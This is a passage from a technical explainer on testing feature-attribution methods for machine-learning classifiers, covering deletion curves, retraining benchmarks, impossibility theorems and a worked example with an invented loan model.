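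The last term also doesn't shrink as calibration improves. With perfect calibration the two sets of scores are identical, but the bound still allows a mean squared difference of 4.9. The argument for correcting individual explanations therefore depends on the experiments.

### Is the corrected model still the same model?

Hase and colleagues raise an objection that applies to all these remedies. When a model's confidence falls after a replacement, the replacement must have caused the drop in that model, since nothing else changed. A model that gave sensible predictions on masked inputs would be a different model. They still favour training on masked inputs, because people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data and not its random starting weights. But they recommend training the deployed model this way, so that it is the same model being explained.

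Decker and colleagues reply that a correction is acceptable if it is "information-preserving", meaning that the corrected output has the same mutual information with the label as the original. They prove that this holds if the correction is strictly monotonic in each class's probability, so that higher values stay higher. Temperature scaling preserves information simply because anyone who knows the temperature can undo it.

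This answers only part of the objection. Swapping the probabilities of "tumour" and "healthy" on every scan would also preserve all the information, but it would reverse every prediction. A temperature can't do this because it keeps the classes in the same order for each input. Sridhar and colleagues' matrix has to reorder the classes to turn "healthy" back into "tumour", so the defence by monotonicity doesn't cover it.

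Temperatures change the size of the drops, and sometimes the ranking of features. With two classes, leave-one-out rankings stay the same because every removal of one feature gets the same temperature. With three classes, the rankings can change. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and −10 after removing feature A, and 2, 0 and 0 after removing feature B. The first class has a probability of 0.73 without A and 0.79 without B, so removing A causes the larger drop. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, so removing B causes the larger drop.

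The raw drop measures how the deployed model responds to masked inputs, which matters if real inputs have blank fields or black borders. The corrected drop is often a better estimate of how much evidence a feature provides, but it depends on the data and targets used to fit the correction. A careful report would give both and treat the importance of a feature that ranks highly on only one as unresolved.

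*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) leaves the classifier's logits unchanged and multiplies the probability for each masked image by a familiarity score. The score ranges from 0 for an image that looks no more familiar than a plain grey one to 1 for an image that looks as familiar as the original. This reduces the influence of confident predictions on nonsensical images. It doesn't help when masking makes the probability too low, because multiplying by a score of at most 1 can't raise it. The method also requires a second network trained to judge familiarity.

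### Checking with output probabilities alone

An analyst who has only query access and no labels can still detect most of these problems. The most general check is to compare the classifier's average probability for each class with and without masking. If a classifier handled missing features ideally, its output for a masked input would be the average of its outputs over everything that might be behind the mask. Over many inputs, masking would then leave the average probabilities unchanged, provided the masks are random and don't depend on what they cover. If the average probability of a tumour is 0.60 on clean scans and 0.15 on half-masked ones, the model is reacting to the masks. Unlike counting predicted classes, this comparison doesn't wrongly flag the ideal classifier that outputs 0.6 for every blank scan. However, equal averages don't prove that a model handles masking well, because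 errors in opposite directions can cancel.

A few hundred inputs are enough for a first look, and the following checks can use the same ones:

1. Repeat the averages at several levels of masking, since a model can do well at 10% and fail at 50%.
2. Query the fully masked input. Its probabilities should be close to the clean averages, and a blank scan that gets 0.99 for "healthy" is a clear sign of trouble.
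3. Mask areas that cannot matter, such as the empty corners of a scan. The drops there show how much the mask alone can do, and a drop of similar size elsewhere is not good evidence of reliance.
4. Change the replacement, for example from black to grey or from one mask token to another, and compare the rankings of the features.
5. Keep the masked area the same but change its shape. If scattered squares lower the probability much more than one solid block in the same part of the image, the pattern itself is probably having an effect.

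None of these checks reliably detects a model that stays confident on inputs reduced to nonsense. To test for this, the analyst can delete the lowest-scoring features one at a time, as Feng and colleagues did, and read what is left. If the probability is still 0.9 when only the word "did" remains, small drops for the other words don't show that the model ignored them in the full question.

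## Grading explanations by confidence drops

Analysts can also use confidence drops to test explanations produced by other methods. For any ranking of features, whether it comes from gradients, a network's attention weights or a radiologist's judgement, removing the top features should lower the model's confidence more than removing the bottom ones. Checking this takes a few more queries. This tests the explanation's faithfulness, or how well it matches what the model does.

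### Deletion and insertion curves

For a deletion curve, the analyst removes features in order, highest-ranked first, and records the probability of the original class after each step. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion curve starts from an empty input, such as a black or blurred image, and adds features in the same order, so a large area is good. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the two areas for N features as averages over k from 1 to N:

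deletion area = (1/N) Σ f(x without the top k features)

insertion area = (1/N) Σ f(the top k features alone)

Suppose a film-review classifier uses four words: "superb", "wonderful", "funny" and "Tuesday". Either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough for a 0.85 probability of a positive review, and adding "funny" raises this to 0.95. Without "superb" or "wonderful", the probability is 0.10 if "funny" is present and 0.05 if it isn't. "Tuesday" has no effect.

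The Shapley values are 0.41 each for "superb" and "wonderful", 0.08 for "funny" and zero for "Tuesday". The leave-one-out scores are 0.10 for "funny" and zero for the other three words, so their order in the table is arbitrary.

| Words removed | Shapley: superb, wonderful, funny, Tuesday | Leave-one-out: funny, Tuesday, superb, wonderful |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| first word | 0.95 | 0.85 |
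| first two | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| first three | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| all four | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Deletion area | 0.29 | 0.65 |

A random order has an average deletion area of 0.55. Leave-one-out does worse, at 0.58, even after averaging over every way of breaking the tie. The insertion areas are 0.90 for the Shapley order, 0.77 for a random order and 0.53 for the leave-one-out order.

Redundancy also distorts the start of the curve. Removing "superb" alone doesn't change the predicted probability, while removing "funny" lowers it by 0.10. Leave-one-out would therefore score better on a test that removed only the top word, even though it ranks a minor word first.

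A catalogue by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes many variants of these tests. Analysts may remove a fixed share of the features at once or remove them step by step. Some start with the least relevant features, in which case the probability should stay high for as long as possible. Analysts also record different outputs, including accuracy and loss. Some variants are equivalent, since inserting the highest-ranked features first produces the same altered inputs as deleting the lowest-ranked first, in reverse order, as long as the replacement for missing features is the same.

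### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, average drop and infidelity

Some explanations pick out a set of features, R, without ranking them. For these, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe two scores that DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

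A high comprehensiveness score is good. A low sufficiency score is also good, despite the name, because it means that R alone nearly preserves the prediction. In the film review, "superb" and "wonderful" together have a comprehensiveness of 0.85 and a sufficiency of 0.10. "Superb" alone also has a sufficiency of 0.10, but its comprehensiveness is zero.

Average drop percentage is a similar score for images. The analyst scales the explanation map to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it, and computes the fall in the class probability as a percentage of the original probability. A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 counts as 25%. The score is the average over many images, and lower is better. However, a map that is close to 1 almost everywhere has a drop near zero even if it explains little, because it leaves the image nearly unchanged.

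Infidelity tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. For scores φ and a random change I to the input, it is

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

the average squared difference between the drop that the scores predict and the actual drop. Lower is better. The result depends on which changes the analyst samples. If each change removes one random word from the film review, leave-one-out scores have an infidelity of exactly zero, compared with 0.083 for Shapley values. If every change removes "superb" and "wonderful" together, the leave-one-out scores predict no drop when the actual drop is 0.85. Their infidelity is then 0.72, and that of the Shapley values is 0.001.

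Sampling also means that infidelity takes many model evaluations to measure. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) used 640 in *The Directed Prediction Change* because smaller samples gave noisy results.

### Methods that share the test's assumptions

A method that searches for removals with large effects will do well on a test that measures those effects. Schinagl and colleagues optimise the test scores directly by training a network to draw explanation maps, with the deletion area minus the insertion area as the main part of the training loss. On ImageNet photographs, with a vision transformer as the classifier, the network's maps had an average deletion area of 0.138, compared with 0.142 for the best of eight other methods. Three more optimisation steps on each test image reduced the network's average to 0.121.

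Those figures show that the training worked, but they are weak evidence that the maps describe the classifier better. Schinagl and colleagues describe both areas as proxies for the quality of an explanation. They also warn that optimising single pixels could exploit quirks of the classifier, so they train on blocks of pixels with varying sizes and positions. On average drop percentage, which was not a training target, the method without the extra steps scored 15.9%, worse than two of the older methods, which scored 11.2% and 12.5%.

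Ordinary removal methods can have a milder version of this advantage if they use the same replacement as the test. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured it in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. Their test filled gaps in photographs from the surrounding pixels and used a scale on which a random ranking scores zero and higher is better. Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with the same filling and 0.40 when computed with the average colour. The best method of another kind scored 0.35, so Shapley values ranked first even without the shared replacement.

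The output scale can also affect the grade. Iselborn and colleagues follow what they call common practice by computing explanations from logits and testing them on probabilities, which favours methods whose feature rankings stay the same on both scales. In Delaunay's comparison, however, matching the scales gave KernelSHAP no significant advantage.

Removal tests suit some kinds of explanation better than others. Iselborn and colleagues found that a removal test scored the gradient barely above a random ranking, even for linear models, where the gradient is exact. The test's result also depends on how far each feature is from its replacement, so in the earlier investment example the test would count the gradient's correct ranking as a mistake.

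The direction of the replacement causes a further problem. If raising a feature raises the class score and the replacement is higher than the original value, removing the feature raises the score. The gradient predicts this, but the usual test counts it against the gradient. Iselborn and colleagues correct for this by reversing the sign of the score change when the attribution and the replacement point in opposite directions. Their version needs 40 model evaluations, while infidelity needs 640.

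### Separating lost information from masking artifacts

A steep deletion curve can also come from missingness bias. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, try to put a limit on how much of the drop comes from this bias. They blurred pixels in ImageNet photographs and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-50. F is the area above the accuracy curve when they blurred the most important pixels first, and U is the area when they blurred the least important first. Each area is the sum of a part due to lost information and a part due to artifacts.

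They then blurred each photograph again, using the ranking from a different, randomly chosen photograph and shifting it by 10 to 100 pixels. Such a ranking carries no information about the picture, so any difference between the two orders, F′ − U′, should come from artifacts alone. If lost information never raises accuracy, the artifact part of U is at most U, and therefore

artifact part of F ≤ U + max(F′ − U′, 0).

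For example, if F is 0.14, U is 0.03 and F′ − U′ is 0.02, artifacts account for at most 0.05 of F, so lost information accounts for between 0.09 and 0.14. After allowing for artifacts, all four gradient methods that Brocki and Chung tested still beat a random ranking, and SmoothGrad did best.

The method assumes that, on average, borrowed masks cause artifacts as strong as those the original masks cause. This is doubtful when an artifact depends on how the mask matches the picture. For example, Balasubramanian and Feizi's shirt-shaped masks would have a different effect on a photograph of a dog.

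### Removing features and retraining

In 2019, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a more drastic solution, ROAR (remove and retrain), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It has four steps:

1. Explain the model's prediction for every example in the training and test data.
2. Remove the highest-ranked share of features from each example.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training data.
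4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data.

A large fall in accuracy counts in favour of the explanation method. The new model was trained on masked inputs, so they no longer fall outside its training distribution. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained model is not the model being explained. Suppose a classifier uses only "superb", although "wonderful" appears in the same reviews. A correct explanation names "superb". After ROAR removes that word everywhere, the new classifier can learn to use "wonderful" and stay accurate, so the correct explanation gets a bad grade.

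Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, a 2026 conference paper, that ROAR in effect tests whether an explanation finds everything useful for the task, when an explanation of a model only has to find what that model uses. They also identify a more specific cause of the poor results, which they call the sign issue. Removing the features with the highest scores first leaves those with large negative scores in place. Many of these lie on the object itself, because they are evidence for the right class but stronger evidence for a rival.

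With softmax, a feature can raise a class's logit but lower its probability by raising another class's logit more. Suppose a bird's hooked beak adds 1 to the logit for "kite" and 3 to the logit for "bald eagle", and the logits on the full picture are 2 for "kite", 1 for "bald eagle" and 0 for a third class. The probability of "kite" is 0.665. Without the beak, the logits are 1, −2 and 0, and the probability rises to 0.705. The beak therefore scores −0.04 for "kite" and stays in the picture when features with positive scores are removed. A network retrained on the remaining features can then use the beak to recognise kites.

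Cai and colleagues tested three gradient methods on three sets of small images, removing 90% of the features. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random removal, as in 2019. When they ranked features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, this also removed features with negative scores. In one example with integrated gradients, accuracy then fell to 6% below its level after random removal. This supports their account, because the only change was which features counted as important.

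They also reversed the test, keeping the top 10% of features and retraining on those, so that high accuracy indicates a good explanation. Integrated gradients came first on all three datasets, as they had expected from its theory. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the test replaced removed features with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, which gives the method the kind of advantage that Blücher and colleagues measured. Whether the expected method wins is also a poor way to judge a test.

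Full retraining is slow, so Cai and colleagues propose retraining only the network's final layer, using 10% of the training data and 10% of the training rounds. This is about 100 times faster and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so the tested model is closer to the one being explained. They tested this on ImageNet, first keeping the top features and then removing them, and scored each method by the area between the two accuracy curves. Integrated gradients scored 21.5 on a convolutional network but only 3.3 on a transformer, where it was nearly indistinguishable from a random ranking.

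### Conflicting results

Blücher and colleagues showed how much a test's details can affect its outcome. They compared six explanation methods and a random ranking under 40 set-ups, which combined five replacements for the removed patches, four patch counts and two networks. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the methods when the most influential patches were removed first, and 23 when the least influential were removed first. With patches from random training images as the replacement, integrated gradients came first of three well-known methods in one removal order and last in the other. With patches from an image generator, its positions were reversed. A researcher could probably have made a preferred method rank first by choosing the set-up.

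Much of the disagreement comes from how quickly confidence falls under random removal. If it collapses almost at once, even an excellent ranking can't make it fall much faster, so removing the most influential patches first reveals little. If confidence stays high under random removal, removing the least influential first reveals little. Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract one area from the other:

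combined score = area with least influential first − area with most influential first

In the film review, the combined score is 0.39 for the Shapley order and −0.35 for the leave-one-out order in the table. A random order scores zero on average. Across the 40 set-ups, the combined score gave only seven different rankings, which differed mostly in how they ordered the weaker methods. This consistency is useful for comparing papers, but a consistent test can still rank methods incorrectly.

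Shanklin and colleagues prove that the standard criteria can conflict even when the model, the input and the replacement are fixed. They construct a four-feature model and three explanations of one of its predictions. The table gives their results on a probability scale, with sufficiency and comprehensiveness computed from each explanation's two highest-scoring features.

| Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
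|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion. Infidelity here is calculated by removing one feature at a time, so the first explanation, which lists the four leave-one-out drops, gets a perfect score.

They think none of these criteria is a faulty measurement of the others. Highlighting a set of words could mean that the prediction needs them or that they are enough for the prediction, and an explanation can be right in one sense and wrong in the other. The analyst has to decide which meaning is intended based on how the explanation will be used.

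The main example is the notice that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving credit history and card use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting the card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either reason listed. If the card use was a clerical error, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it. Leave-one-out scores would catch this case, but they would miss redundant reasons.

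This account explains conflicts between criteria better than it explains Blücher and colleagues' results. Choosing between grey patches and generated ones may mean choosing between different questions, or just between better and worse ways of removing the same information. Shanklin and colleagues leave this open.

### Comparisons that the tests support

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, by Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), shows why a random ranking is an essential control. They trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on maps of semiconductor wafers and paired each with an explanation method suited to its design. These methods included Grad-CAM, which weights a network's late feature maps by their gradients, and attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across layers. They also applied RISE to every network. RISE masks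 the image at random thousands of times and gives high scores to pixels that were visible when the probability was high. The table gives deletion areas, with removed pixels set to zero except in the last column.

| Network and its method | Its method | Random ranking | RISE | Its method, blurred pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
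| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Comparisons within a row, excluding the last column, are sound because the network, images and replacement stay the same. In these comparisons, attention rollout ordered the pixels of ViT-Tiny far better than chance, while Grad-CAM did little or no better than chance on ResNet18 and DenseNet121. Without the random column, readers might have mistaken 0.486 for a respectable result.

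Comparing the first column from row to row is riskier. ViT-Tiny's advantage came from the explanation method, not from the network being easier to explain. RISE did about equally well on all four networks, and when Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny, the deletion area was 0.492, no better than chance.

The last column can't be compared directly with the others. With blurred pixels, ResNet18 has the lowest area and ViT-Tiny is close to the highest. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small defect leaves part of it visible, which penalises maps that pick out small defects precisely. Without a random ranking tested with the same blur, we can't tell which methods beat chance in the blurred results.

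RISE's low deletion areas also call for some caution, because RISE sets masked pixels to zero and tracks the class probability, as the deletion test does. But using the same replacement as the test didn't guarantee a low area. On photographs of manufactured objects, RISE had deletion areas of 0.71 to 0.94 for the three networks also tested with Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM had lower areas on all three.

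Subtracting each network's random area makes comparisons between networks fairer, because a deletion area of 0.40 is good if random rankings average 0.70 and bad if they average 0.30. The comparison still isn't completely fair. The area can't go below zero, so the largest possible improvement is 0.70 for the first network and 0.30 for the second.

A fair comparison shows only that one ranking predicts the effects of these removals better than another. Both rankings could miss features the model relies on, and checking for that requires a test with a known answer. A low deletion area also doesn't mean that a map marks the right part of the picture. On the photographs of manufactured objects, attention rollout overlapped most with the defects people had marked, but it had the worst deletion area of the four pairings.

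## Testing whether a score shows what the model relies on

Researchers can check an explanation directly if they already know the correct one. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko did this in 2008 with five artificial problems whose rules they knew, measuring how far their method's explanations were from the true ones. One problem was parity, where the class depends on whether the number of relevant features equal to 1 is odd or even. On this problem, the distance from the true explanation was 0.01 for a decision tree and 0.39 for naive Bayes.

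Naive Bayes can't learn the parity rule because it weighs each feature separately, and in a parity problem no single feature carries any information about the class. It gives every input nearly the same probability, so the drops in its confidence are all close to zero. These scores are far from the rule because the model didn't learn it, so the larger distance doesn't mean that the explanations were wrong.

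The true explanation can refer to the data or to the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines it by the model, even if the model has learned something false, but many tests use the data as a stand-in for the model. In one benchmark from *AGOP-IxG* (2026), 15 of 20 columns are pure noise, and the correct scores come from the formula that generated the labels, not from the trained network. The benchmark uses only inputs that the network classified correctly, but a network can classify an input correctly and still give some weight to a noise column. The benchmark would penalize a method for correctly reporting that weight.

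*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) has a similar weakness. Its images show circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and the correct map is defined as the whole shape. The backgrounds don't predict the label, so a good network should ignore them. But the network might recognise a triangle from one corner, and then a map of the whole triangle would be wrong.

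The safest solution is to know both the model and the data. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs artificial data with handcrafted models because many different models can fit the same data equally well. Delaunay came close to this with his planted rules, since he explained only predictions where the model had followed the rule.

### Networks with known behaviour

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of small networks by hand. The networks classify strings of the letters a to d by whether they contain an a with a b somewhere after it, or one of three other such pairs. One network counts letters and pairs. Another imitates a finite-state machine, which stores only its current state. Both classify every string correctly.

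In the string "aacb", the answer depends on the two a's and the b. For the counting network, replacing one a with zeros changes nothing, because the other a still forms a pair with the b. Both a's therefore score zero. For the state machine, zeros act as a reset, so the network carries on as if the string began at the next letter. Nobody could guess this from outside the network. Replacing the c leaves only "b", which changes the answer, so the irrelevant c gets credit.

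Hao also deleted the highest-scoring letter from each of 100 strings, recomputed the scores and repeated this until no pair remained. Deletion is a fair way to remove letters here because every shorter string is still a valid input. The table gives the average percentage of each string that had to be deleted, so lower is better.

| Method | Counting network | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
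| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible order | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Occlusion beat the random order on both networks, despite its mistakes on single letters. Recomputing the scores after each deletion probably helped, because a redundant letter gets a nonzero score once its substitutes are gone. Integrated gradients were nearly perfect on one network and nearly useless on the other, although the two networks give the same answers. A method that passes a test on one model may therefore fail on another model that gives the same answers.

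Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, tested explanations of an ordinary image classifier on inputs they built. They started from an image of random noise and adjusted the pixels in small patches until the patches had a chosen effect on the network. In the null-feature test, one patch activates class A. The other activates class B but does not change the output for A, whether or not the first patch is present. An explanation of A should give the second patch no credit. In the saturation test, either of two patches alone produces the same output as both together, so an explanation should give them equal credit.

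The table gives some of the results. The null-feature column is an average over 1,000 generated inputs, and lower is better. The saturation column is the correlation between the credit given to the two patches, and higher is better.

| Method | Null feature | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.243 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.212 |
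| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.221 |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction when everything else is removed. It almost never credits the null patch, but when either of two patches is enough, it tends to credit only one. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient, scores best on the saturation test. Khakzar and colleagues warn against trusting this result, because a method that highlights everything will also highlight both patches. Guided backpropagation's null-feature score suggests that it does highlight everything.

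DeepSHAP quickly approximates Shapley values. If each patch counts as one feature, the null patch's exact Shapley value is zero, so DeepSHAP's score of 1.03 is evidence against the approximation, not against Shapley values. Khakzar and colleagues describe the null-feature measure as a share of all the credit, but a share can exceed 1 only if positive and negative scores cancel. The figures make more sense as the null patch's credit divided by the real patch's.

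Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that no one has established how such generated patches relate to correct scores. They trained networks to assign one fixed label to any image with a certain watermark. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the network gave that label to 100% of watermarked images, and its accuracy on clean images was 92.8%, compared with 94.3% for an ordinary network. They then used attribution methods to score the pixels of watermarked images, restored the highest-scoring pixels to their values in the clean original, and checked whether the label changed back. This test needs no grey patches or invented replacements because the clean original supplies the pixel values.

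Gradient methods and methods that integrate gradients generally beat those based on a network's late feature maps. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, and integration methods did best on traffic signs. Yang and colleagues left out occlusion, LIME and SHAP, citing their unreliability and computational cost, so the results don't show how well confidence drops would do. They also measured how much of the watermark each method found. But a network may need only part of the watermark, and a method that marked only that part would get a low score even if it was correct.

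### An impossibility theorem

Tests like these can show that a method fails on certain models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Someone who sees only a feature's Shapley value or integrated gradients score may do no better than guessing how the model's output changes when that feature changes a little.

The theorem has three main conditions:

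- Completeness, as with integrated gradients: the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, which can also be an average over a dataset.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
- A rich class of models: for any behaviour near the input that the user wants to detect, the class includes models that behave this way nearby and follow straight lines with a bend elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

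The baseline must also include some values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

Suppose a model predicts loan approval from income alone. The applicant earns $50,000, and the baseline is $30,000. Since income is the only feature, completeness requires its score to equal the model's output at $50,000 minus its output at $30,000. The table shows four possible models.

| Approval probability at $30,000 | At $50,000 | At $55,000 | Score for income |
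|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

When a feature's score is 0.20, raising the feature's value can help, hurt or do nothing. The models in the top and bottom rows respond to a raise in the same way, but their scores have opposite signs.

The proof generalises this example to any behaviour near the input and any score. It constructs a model that uses only the feature in question and has the chosen behaviour near the input, then changes its output farther away until the average output produces the chosen score. Linearity ensures that the other features don't affect this score. Two models with opposite behaviour near the input can therefore have the same score, so no rule based on the score can tell them apart.

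Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of statistical tests. Specificity is the probability of no alarm when the model lacks the behaviour in question, and sensitivity is the probability of an alarm when it has it, each taken for the worst model in the class. For any test that uses only the scores,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin flip reaches 0.5 + 0.5, so it does as well as the best such test.

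Mistakes can be common on average, even though worst cases may be rare. For example, suppose a model is f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At the input x = 1, with a baseline spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the score is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the answers about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image test was hard because each feature was a single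 pixel.

A Shapley value near zero doesn't show that a feature has no effect, but Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that used such values to conclude that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival.

### What the theorem leaves untouched

The theorem covers only attribution methods that are complete and linear, so Sarpong and Commey's summary of it as a limit on all attribution methods is too broad. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always detects sensitivity to small enough changes. Most methods also work on linear models, a class too simple for the theorem to apply to.

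Leave-one-out scores are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but they have the same problem. In a model that uses only one feature, the leave-one-out score equals the Shapley value, so both are misleading for the four income models.

The scores are still meaningful despite the theorem. With a fixed replacement, a leave-one-out score is exactly how much the probability falls when the feature is set to the replacement value. If a Shapley value computed with fixed or marginal replacement is nonzero, the model's output must depend on that feature for some inputs, though these may be far from the one being explained.

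*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, in a proof checked in Lean, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Suppose two versions of a loan model are equally accurate, but one uses an applicant's card balance and the other uses the closely related monthly card payment. A ranking that stays the same for both versions must be wrong about at least one of them, unless it leaves the two features tied.

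### Querying the model directly

Someone with a specific question can often answer it by querying the model, without computing scores. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1, the output can change by at most 1 for each unit of the feature, and the question is whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01 or more. If it does at some value, the output also differs from the original at every feature value less than 0.01 away. Five queries, in steps of 0.01, are therefore enough to detect any such change.

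Testing with direct queries gets much harder when features change together. For ten features and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a real effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms. The guarantee also depends on knowing how steeply the model's output can change, which people rarely do, and a decision tree's output can jump at any point. Direct queries work best for questions about a few specific changes.

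### A procedure, applied to an invented loan classifier

The classifier in this example is invented. It predicts whether an applicant will default, using four columns: missed payments, a debt in collections, a short credit history and income. The log-odds of default are

z = −2 + 4 × (missed payments or collections) + (short history) − (income − 50)/20,

where income is in thousands of dollars and "yes" counts as 1. The first bracket is 1 if either entry is present, and having both adds nothing more. The lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 30%.

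One applicant has all three marks against them and earns $50,000, so z is 3 and the predicted risk is 0.953. The analyst sees the probabilities but not the formula. They replace each "yes" with "no", and income with the average, which is also $50,000.

| Feature removed | Risk after removal | Confidence drop |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| Missed payments | 0.953 | 0 |
| Collections | 0.953 | 0 |
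| Income | 0.953 | 0 |

It looks as if the applicant's short credit history explains the refusal, and this is the conclusion to check.

The test starts with a question that the model's outputs could answer, such as "Which entries would have to change for this applicant to be approved?" The question "Which features matter?" is too vague, because almost any ranking would count as an answer. The first ranking already looks doubtful, since removing its top feature leaves the risk at 0.881, far above the cutoff.

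Next, the analyst adds a column of random numbers to their own table and removes it before each query, so the model cannot use it. The column's leave-one-out score should be zero. Any other score points to a bug, or to outputs that vary between identical calls. With conditional replacement, a nonzero Shapley value could also mean that the column is correlated with a real one by chance. Here the column scores zero, but so do missed payments, collections and income, so the method hasn't distinguished these three from a column that the model never receives.

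This check is weaker for text, because whatever the analyst inserts becomes part of the model's input. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes tests that insert random distractors and realistic ones that resemble valid features. If a distractor gets a high score, the method may be wrong, or the distractor may have affected the output. Comparing the outputs with and without the distractor helps distinguish these two cases.

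The analyst then duplicates a feature that has a clear score, listing short history twice and sending the model a "no" only when both copies are removed. The predictions for full records don't change, but removing either copy alone now causes no drop, whereas removing the original feature caused a drop of 0.072. The other features' zero scores could also be due to redundancy.

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a requirement that recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor looks important. Their formula discards the copy's score and compares the remaining scores with the original explanation, so it penalises methods that split the credit between copies. It seems fairer to add the copies' scores. The Shapley value of short history is 0.098 in the original table. With two copies,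 each gets 0.055, and the total of 0.111 is close to the original value.

The analyst can also remove features jointly, starting with the top of the ranking. If the predicted risk stays high after every feature with a nonzero score is removed, the ranking is missing something. That happens here, where short history is the only feature with a nonzero score and the risk stays high without it. The analyst therefore tries removing all six pairs. Five of them lower the risk by 0.072 or less, but removing missed payments and collections together lowers it by 0.684, to 0.269, so these two entries are redundant with each other.

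Removing whole groups of related columns, such as everything about late or unpaid debts, helps when there are many columns. With only four columns, the analyst can query all 16 coalitions. The Shapley values are 0.37 each for missed payments and collections, 0.10 for short history and zero for income.

Repeating the measurement with a second replacement value and a second scale tests how much a score depends on the analyst's choices. If the score changes a lot, it reflects those choices as well as the model. For example, replacing the applicant's income with $30,000 raises the predicted risk to 0.982, and replacing it with $70,000 lowers the risk to 0.881. The model does use income, and income scored zero because of the fixed replacement value. Averaging over the two new incomes would nearly hide the effect, because the rise partly cancels the fall and leaves a drop of only 0.021.

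In log-odds, removing short history lowers the output by 1, and removing missed payments and collections together lowers it by 4. Removing only missed payments or only collections still doesn't change the output, so saturation doesn't explain their scores of zero.

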